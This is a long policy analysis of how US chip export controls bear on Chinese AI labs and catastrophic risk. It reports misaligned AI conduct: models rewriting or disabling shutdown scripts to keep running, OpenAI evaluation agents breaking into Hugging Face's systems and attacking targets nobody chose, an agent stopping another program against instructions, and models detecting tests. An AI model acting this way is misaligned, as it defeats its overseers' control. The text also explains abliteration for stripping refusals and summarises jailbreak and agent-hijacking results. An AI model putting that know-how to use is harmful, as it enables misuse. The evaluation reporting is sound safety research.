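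McGuire argues that Beijing will make concessions on safety only under pressure, which suggests that chip denial could even increase engagement. The 2026 talks don't settle whether this is true, because pressure doesn't explain their timing well. They resumed in a year when Washington was licensing H200s and continued after it tightened the rules again. Beijing's interest in AI safety also predates the talks by years. The new hacking abilities of frontier models explain the timing better, and they would have worried both governments regardless of the chip rules.

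Several other disputes would keep Chinese labs and Western safety institutions apart even if the chip rules disappeared. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing objected strongly (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The dispute over distillation also makes it awkward for American and Chinese labs to cooperate on safety. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the chip curbs as one strain on US-China relations, along with an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington.

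Chip denial is one of the most prominent disputes in the US-China rivalry, so it probably makes cooperation somewhat harder. The Entity List threatens contact between researchers more directly. The trade truce and the suspension of the affiliates rule expire on 10 January 2027. If that rule comes into force, the restrictions will cover many more Chinese organisations, and Western lawyers will advise against many more meetings.

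## How dangerous are the models that Chinese labs have released?

By the summer of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models could carry out long stretches of a cyberattack on a weakly defended network, and their safeguards did little to prevent this. The best American closed models were considerably more capable, and British and American government testers estimated that the Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind. Evidence of actual harm is much harder to find than evidence of capability, partly because nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded weights.

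### What users can change after downloading

People who download a model's weights can run it without its developer's guardrails, and they can remove the refusals that the model learned in training.

One way is to train the model further on harmful examples. Another, called abliteration, needs no training. The user gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and records its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a direction, *r*, that roughly corresponds to refusing. With *r* scaled to length one, the user edits the weights so that each activation *x* becomes

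x − (r · x) r

The product r · x measures how far an activation x points in the refusal direction r. Subtracting the activation's component in that direction removes most refusals and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, therefore argues that developers should release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that openly releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

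The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do. A weak model gives a criminal little help even without refusals, so outside testers measure a model's abilities as well as its safeguards.

### From DeepSeek's R1 to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones, including GPT-5. When testers used a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on this version of R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

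CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and the Trump administration told it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. That is a good reason to compare its findings with other testers' results, which mostly agree with them.

In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American models. Seven months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

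In one of CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also resisted every publicly known attack that CAISI used to try to hijack it as an agent, a clear improvement on R1. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Those tasks looked like ordinary security work, whereas the 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, so an attacker can get the same help by leaving out the purpose.

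SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyber or dual-use biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its finding doesn't show how useful they were.

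CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added guardrails, as someone who had downloaded it would, but tested the American models with the guardrails that the public encounters. The comparison therefore reflects how each company released its model as well as how it trained it. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so an attacker who removed them would get more help than CAISI did.

### Kimi K3 and the American frontier

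A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the American models' guardrails for the test so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

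K3 never managed to run its own code, the most serious outcome, so its score doesn't mean that it could take over the browser software through a third of the flaws. The most capable models ran their own code for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's score was closer to those of the American models that ordinary customers could buy. In CAISI's test two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two reports, so small gaps between scores from different reports mean little.

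The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven.

Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

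1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

One success in ten attempts is very weak evidence, though, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulation is also easier than most real attacks because it gives the model initial access to the network, contains a path that its designers know will work, and has no defenders to notice failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

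GLM-5.2 was particularly weak at long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found the model about as strong technically as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short, well-defined tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, and the other two models did better on them. K3's progress from step 11 to step 17 suggests that Chinese developers were reducing this weakness, though Moonshot later limited the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro.

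K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published these results four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they had evidently tested a hosted version. Moonshot could have put stronger guardrails around that version but had not.

### Refusing misuse and accepting shutdown

The 2026 tests by Chinese organisations cover loss of control as well as misuse. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that gives models a risk index based on their dangerous abilities and the strength of their safeguards. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the indices for Qwen and DeepSeek rose and then fell, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 on one safeguards test, and only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on all the safeguards tests.

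Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A model can learn to refuse questions about weapons without learning to let people interrupt it during a long task. In August, Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in method may account for part of the increase.

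DeepSeek also paid Concordia to test the August version of V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise the findings. Concordia compared the model with V4 Pro's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it could help users troubleshoot laboratory work.

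Jailbreaks that adapted to V4 Pro's replies cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running in 40% of relevant cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia published this result on 26 November 2026, and *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reported on the assessment two days later. Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran a different test on the smaller V4.1 Flash, with results that appeared in October. That model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

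Fangcun's result suggests that V4.1 Flash was mostly trying to finish its task, since a plain instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour. But in another long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory despite an instruction not to interfere. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so it would have had trouble escaping human control even when it resisted shutdown. V4 Pro often recognised that the shutdown test was a test, so its behaviour in real use could be better or worse.

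### Qwen's record

Nine of the 15 models in CAICT's July 2025 evaluations were Alibaba's Qwen models. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, but doesn't report which models got which rating. Only four of the 15 did better than medium, so at least five of the Qwen models must have rated medium or worse.

*A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text, alongside GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. GPT-5.2 performed most consistently, while Qwen3-VL and the others did well on some kinds of test and poorly on others. The report measured how safely the models responded, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the British and American tests of hacking ability.

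AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro for its July study because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight hacking model. Qwen's popularity makes its risks harder to measure, because people have published hundreds of thousands of modified versions. Testing Alibaba's original reveals little about how safe a version is if someone has changed its safety training.

### How much time the lag gives defenders

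The lag between the strongest closed models and released models gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without guardrails. The measured length of this lag depends on the tester and the task.

| Model | Tester and subject | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
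| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, overall ability | Frontier of about August 2025 | About 8 months |

On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that Anthropic had released seven months earlier. That model wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even then, so this result isn't in the table.

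CAISI estimates overall ability with a method from school testing. The method gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. A 400-point lead in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points better has about a 91% chance. This lets CAISI combine tests of varying difficulty, but K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain.

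AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability had shrunk from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. If the shorter lag applied to these models, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. K3, released three months after Mythos Preview, still fell well short of it.

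The labs can also lengthen the lag by delaying a release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks help those partners fix flaws they already know about, but a hospital with old software and a small IT department needs far longer. Even four to seven months may not be enough for the hospital, particularly if it has no access to the closed models that find the flaws.

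The Chinese models also cost less to use. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro usually doesn't get as far. These estimates use the developers' prices, and someone who ran the weights privately would have different costs. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

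Beijing allowed the open release of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. Webster concludes from this that Chinese officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. They may have thought that the gains in influence and trade outweighed the risk.

### Measured ability and recorded harm

The tests measure what the models can do in a laboratory, not how often criminals use them or whether those criminals would have failed without them. The best-documented cases of AI-driven hacking involve American closed models, partly because their developers can see what customers do. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have been able to see what they were doing.

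Evidence about Chinese models is usually less direct. In September 2025 the security company Straiker described Villager, a tool that uses DeepSeek models to direct ordinary hacking software, and reported about 10,000 downloads in two months. The download count doesn't measure attacks, and some of the users were probably security professionals testing their own systems. But Villager shows that developers were already building Chinese models into tools that attackers could use.

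GLM-5.2 worried security specialists soon after its release in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. Both skills are also useful to defenders, who have to find flaws before they can fix them.

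A shortage of recorded cases is weak evidence that the models are safe, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used and victims may not realise that AI was involved. Still, K3's results suggest that mid-2026 models are unlikely to carry out a wave of fully automatic attacks on well-defended companies. The more immediate danger is that the models help attackers with some skill work faster and more cheaply.

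### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, discovered that AI agents had broken into some of its internal systems. The agents had taken passwords and other credentials and moved between its servers over a weekend. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had taken part.

Hugging Face had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours rather than days to reconstruct the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the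 credentials and attack data inside the company.

Hugging Face's account credits the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the attack after it was detected, although Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also credits the model with detecting it. An AI-assisted monitoring system had raised the alarm, and the company doesn't name the model behind that system. GLM-5.2 helped the company understand the break-in, which is valuable in deciding which passwords to replace and which machines to rebuild, but there is no evidence that GLM-5.2 stopped the intruders.

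Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but any security team could face the same problem. It recommends choosing and checking a capable local model before an emergency. The work did not require a Chinese model, but the strongest open-weight model available that month was Chinese.

Published weights also help people who inspect models. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own machines without asking Z.ai for access, and some of AISI's safety research requires the weights. After K3's weights came out, Anzen Research, a small auditing group, published a safety audit with all its logs and settings so that others could repeat it. Anzen found that rates of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations, and that K3 almost always detected that it was being tested. Some of the refusals Anzen recorded came from the hosting provider's filters rather than from K3, and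 a tester with access only to a hosted version might not have discovered this.

### Which results would change if the models were closed

If Moonshot closed K3's weights, the model would still score 32% on ExploitBench and complete one simulated attack in ten, because closing the weights doesn't make a model worse at hacking. It would change who could use that ability and whether Moonshot could stop them.

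The safeguards results would change the most. If DeepSeek offered V4 Pro only through its own service and kept the guardrails on, the 12% shutdown figure would be more relevant than the 40% one, and attackers would face the stronger jailbreak defences that Concordia AI measured. But K3 was willing to attack computer systems while Moonshot was still hosting it, which shows that closing the weights doesn't supply safeguards that a company hasn't built.

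A closed developer can keep improving its defences after launch. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, though it could still be jailbroken. A company that learns how to make such an improvement can apply it to all its users at once.

If GLM-5.2's release had been closed, Hugging Face also couldn't have run the model on its own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and this access could prevent guardrails from blocking defenders in an emergency. But the defenders would still have to send the stolen credentials to another company's servers or remove them from the log first.

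## Do these shifts raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe?

Chip denial probably lowers the risk of a global catastrophe slightly, mainly by delaying the most capable Chinese models. But that judgment rests on quantities nobody has measured, and doubling or halving any one of them could reverse it. Catastrophe here means mass harm, most likely from a cyber or biological attack that AI made possible, or from AI systems that escape human control.

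The table lists the main effects that people attribute to the controls, with a rough estimate of how far the controls are responsible for each.

| Effect | Change in risk | Chip denial's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese frontier | Lower | Probably large |
| Wider spread of capable weights | Higher | Some, mostly at start-ups |
| Efficiency methods that anyone can copy | Slightly higher | Small |
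| Training runs below legal compute thresholds | Slightly higher | Small |
| Thinner safety work | Higher | Small |
| Harder bargaining with Beijing | Higher | Some |

Chip denial contributes more to slowing frontier AI development in China than to any of the other shifts, and this slowdown is the only shift that lowers the risk. Open-weight releases may raise the risk by more than the slowdown lowers it, but lifting the controls would remove only a little of that harm, because Chinese labs have other reasons to publish their weights.

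### Slowing China so that American labs can slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the strongest safety argument for denial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the leading AI companies to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it on safety research.

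But Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his essay on why he feared this: Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei therefore also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. By this reasoning, each month that denial adds to the lead gives American labs another month to spend on safety.

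The present lead is too short for this plan. British and American testers put the best Chinese open models roughly four to eight months behind. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as Amodei wants to slow down.

A longer lead makes the world safer only if American labs use the extra time to make their models safer. It is encouraging that Anthropic postponed its next model's main training by two months to work on safeguards. But a lab with far more chips than its rivals can also use them to automate AI research sooner. The worst loss of control so far happened at OpenAI, and slowing DeepSeek does nothing to prevent that kind of accident unless OpenAI slows down too.

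American labs may also be able to slow down even if the US does nothing to hold China back. The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese labs rely heavily on the public abilities of American models, they will slow down when American labs release new abilities more slowly. Nobody has measured how heavily Chinese labs rely on American models in this way. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) doubts that distillation alone could have brought Kimi K3 so close to the best American models. If Chan is right, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, but the American lead would still shrink.

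Bauschard's most serious objection is that a large lead could itself cause a war. A 2025 report from FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Beijing has little reason to take that risk over a six-month lead but more reason if Americans describe their lead as decisive, so the danger grows as denial succeeds.

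It is also unclear how much the controls have delayed Chinese labs. Soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. By mid-2026 Moonshot and Z.ai were close to the frontier too. Stan (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. If the accusation is true, K3 is evidence that the ban was poorly enforced, and we can learn little from it about what a well-enforced ban would do.

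### Huang's case against denial

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, he and like-minded technology figures see AI that helps to build AI as another step in normal development. They think tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste the chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, notes that Huang also opposed slowing down, an idea that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

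The safety argument for keeping Chinese labs dependent on US chips deserves more attention than the commercial one. If a lab that relied on US chips were about to release something extremely dangerous, Washington could threaten to cut off its supply. Washington would lose that leverage once the lab trained on Huawei's Ascend chips instead.

Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. It cites an analysis that estimates Huawei's total computing output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, a gap that could reach 17 times by 2027.

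Beijing's conduct is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. In 2026 it kept hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s out of the mainland to avoid dependence, so Nvidia's offers to sell will not easily make China dependent. Still, Beijing's resistance may be partly a response to earlier American bans, and many Chinese labs would buy more Nvidia chips if the government let them.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as a Tsinghua University researcher pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

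Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will become decisive. If that happens within two or three years, Huawei will not catch up in time, and a delay of several months could matter enormously. If it takes a decade, China can build its own chip industry and the delay disappears. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues for the longer timescale in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, because economies and armies took decades to make full use of earlier technologies such as electricity. AI has improved very quickly since Ding wrote that in May 2026. The history he cites is still a good guide to how slowly armies reorganise, but it doesn't apply to criminals, who can use a downloaded model without reorganising.

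### Dangerous weights and who can run them

The case that chip denial makes the world more dangerous rests mainly on open weights. If the shortage leads a lab to publish a model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers, neither the lab nor anyone else can then manage the risk from that model. Chan estimates that Chinese open models are about 90% as capable as American models, at a fraction of the price. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give a similar figure in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, putting the best open models about 15% behind closed ones.

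Averages like these are of limited use for judging catastrophic risk. A model that is 15% behind overall could still be good enough to help someone make a pathogen, and one that is nearly level could fail at a single essential laboratory step. K3 was close to the frontier in general ability but completed only one of ten simulated network attacks.

Denial also does little to limit the worldwide use of Chinese models after their release, though it restricts their training much more. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the American advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread.

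But slower training also delays dangerous releases. If denial holds a Chinese lab back by six months, its first open model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview appears six months later, which gives defenders more time to fix their software. A fair comparison is between a later, perhaps more open release with denial and an earlier, perhaps more closed one without it.

### Cheaper training

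Large American labs gain the most from efficiency methods in absolute terms, because a method that doubles the output of every chip gives a company with 100,000 chips the equivalent of 100,000 more. Anthropic calls better algorithms a multiplier of compute rather than a substitute for it. If a Chinese lab develops such a method because of the chip shortage and publishes it, American labs may develop AI with dangerous abilities sooner, which works against the purpose of slowing China.

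The other group is people who could never have afforded to train a strong model. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million in December 2024. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as RAND estimated, a model as good as V3 would cost about $700,000 to train two years later. If it falls sixfold a year, Epoch AI's faster rate, the model would cost about $160,000. Someone who trains a model from scratch doesn't have to remove its refusals, because they can leave them out.

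Cheap training adds little danger for now, since anyone who wants a strong model without refusals can download K3 and remove them. It would matter more if labs stopped publishing their best models. Either way, the chip controls are responsible for little of the added danger, because labs with plenty of chips were also learning to train more efficiently.

### Training runs below the legal thresholds

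Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, since a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It exempted all open weights, and BIS has since repealed the rule.

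Efficient training can keep a capable model under such a line. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the EU threshold. V4-Pro's main training run was only about 3% below it. It probably crossed the line once reinforcement learning is included, which the Act also counts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so it would cross after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 17.5 trillion tokens

Alibaba used twice as many for Qwen3. The largest Chinese models are therefore growing past the EU AI Act's threshold despite the chip shortage. DeepSeek's December policy used the Act's term, "systemic risk", which may mean the company expects the law to apply to it.

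The threshold is becoming less useful for catching smaller models with dangerous abilities. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability took exactly 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the Act came into force. Two years later, it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ at RAND's rate of progress and 2.8 × 10²³ at Epoch AI's. A lab could then train such a model while staying well below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it first has to notice the model.

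Chip denial plays a small part in whether models fall below compute thresholds. Anthropic, a leading closed developer in a country with no chip shortage, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the former US threshold would not have covered them. Regulators would do better to use compute to decide which developers to ask for test results, and to use the results to decide what those developers must do.

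### Racing and safety work

Anthropic argues that a close race would weaken safety in both countries, because labs would feel pressure to release models quickly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large American lead should relieve that pressure, at least in the United States.

Ding doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, a team's chance of winning depends on its skill and on how much safety work it skips. When teams know only their own skill, extra competitors raise the risk if skill counts for little and lower it if skill counts for a lot. The model doesn't establish which case describes the United States and China, but it shows that weakening a rival doesn't always make a race safer.

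In 2026, Moonshot and Anthropic both became more cautious as Chinese models came closer to the frontier, which doesn't fit a simple race. The chip shortage seems to have only a minor influence on Chinese labs' safety work, because most tests need little compute.

### Harder bargaining

Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic argues in its paper that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Beijing responded mainly to the part about chips. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation while trying to slow China down.

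The complaint has merit, because a pact to slow down requires each country to trust that the other is not using the pause to get ahead, and the United States is openly trying to widen the gap. But the 2026 talks continued despite a major tightening of the chip rules, so denial has not made bargaining impossible.

Verification may suffer more than the talks. Ding points out that tighter chip controls could hinder on-chip verification, in which hardware in the chips helps show how their owners use them. Inspectors might use it to confirm that nobody was carrying out a forbidden training run. American companies could build it into chips they sold to China but not into Huawei's Ascend chips, and nobody will register smuggled H100s. If denial moves Chinese training onto chips that outsiders cannot monitor, a future treaty would need Huawei's cooperation as well as Nvidia's. Beijing could order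 Huawei to cooperate, but Washington would have less to offer in return.

### A small model of the trade-off

The main trade-off is simple enough to write down. Let *t* be the number of months by which denial delays dangerous Chinese models, and *b* the reduction in catastrophic risk, in percentage points, for each month. Let *q* be the added chance that denial causes a dangerous open release, and *h* the risk that such a release would create. Denial then changes the total risk by

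qh − tb

A negative result means that denial makes the world safer. With invented values of six months, 0.1 points a month, a 10% added chance and 4 points of harm, the result is

0.10 × 4 − 6 × 0.1 = −0.2 points

Each of the next four rows in the table changes one number by a factor of two.

| Invented case | t | b | q | h | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 0.1 | 10% | 4 | −0.2 |
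| Denial delays China by half as long | 3 | 0.1 | 10% | 4 | +0.1 |
| American labs waste half the time | 6 | 0.05 | 10% | 4 | +0.1 |
| Denial has twice the effect on releases | 6 | 0.1 | 20% | 4 | +0.2 |
| A release does twice the harm | 6 | 0.1 | 10% | 8 | +0.2 |
| Long delay, little effect on releases | 12 | 0.1 | 5% | 4 | −1.0 |

Each of the four changes, made alone, reverses the sign of the effect on catastrophic risk, and none is far-fetched. The measured lag of four to eight months includes any lag Chinese labs would have had with unlimited chips, so it is quite possible that chip denial added only three months. An effect of twelve months would require something like the lead that Anthropic hopes for.

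ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* offers some evidence about *q*. In July 2026, ChinaTalk staff estimated how Beijing would handle a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Three of them put the chance of an open release with minimal intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%, and a fourth thought it most likely that the state would keep the model secret. These guesses are for the total chance of an open release, and *q* is only the part that chip denial adds. If the chance were 35% with the controls and 25% without them, *q* would be 10 percentage points.

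That is probably too high. The shortage seems to be a secondary reason for publishing. Since July, Moonshot has curbed a model's hacking ability, Beijing has drafted export controls, and DeepSeek has written rules for withholding weights, though it later took the rules off its website. All of this makes an unrestricted release of a very dangerous model less likely. A lower *q* is the main reason to think that denial reduces the risk on balance.

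We know much less about *b* and *h*. A month is worth more if American labs use it to solve a safety problem than if they use it to build a stronger model. A release that helps someone start a pandemic could be thousands of times worse than one that helps criminals extort hospitals.

The formula also omits some effects. If harder bargaining adds 0.3 points of risk, the starting case goes from −0.2 to +0.1. If six more months of repairs reduce the harm of a release from 4 points to 3, the starting case goes from −0.2 to −0.3. And *q* covers only open releases. In ChinaTalk's secrecy scenario, Beijing keeps the strongest model for itself and uses it to hack poorly defended countries. Then *q* would fall to zero, but those countries would be no safer.

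### Managed access or strict enforcement

Rhodium Group's December 2026 study compares two possible US policies. Under managed access, Chinese companies would rent American computing power through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States would block remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The study estimates that in 2027 the total compute installed in the United States would be seven times the total available to Chinese firms under managed access, and 12 times under strict enforcement. By 2030 the ratio would depend heavily on China's own chip production.

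| Compute gap in 2030 | Chinese chip production disappoints | Chinese chip production succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip production falls short of expectations, strict enforcement of US export controls more than triples the gap in computing power between the two countries. By Tadepalli's rough formula for research progress, Chinese labs with as many staff as American labs would then improve their software 28% as fast as the American labs, compared with 48% if the gap were fivefold. This overstates the difference, because labs that are behind can copy, and because national totals include many chips that no lab uses for research.

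Huang is arguing, in effect, that the policy affects which column we end up in. If strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production succeed, the gap is five times, the same as under managed access with disappointing production, and the United States would have given up its revenue and leverage without widening the gap. If production would succeed or fail regardless of the policy, strict enforcement gives the larger gap in both columns. Beijing's refusal of licensed H200s suggests that it will push equally hard for self-reliance under either policy, though Chinese companies would buy fewer domestic chips if they could rent better ones.

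Labs would probably also behave differently under managed access than under chip denial. With managed access, a start-up could rent enough capacity to serve its own customers, so it would lose more business by publishing its flagship model. Moonshot's marketing staff, who already wanted the revenue from closed models, would have a stronger case for keeping models closed. If a DeepSeek model failed the company's test for publication, DeepSeek could offer it through its own service instead. But the labs could also carry out larger training runs, unless the cloud companies limited what they rented out.

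Managed access also needs Beijing's consent. A Chinese lab would have to put its weights on an American company's servers, and China's draft export controls would require permission to install a restricted model abroad. Beijing might well refuse to let China's best models depend on machines that Washington could switch off.

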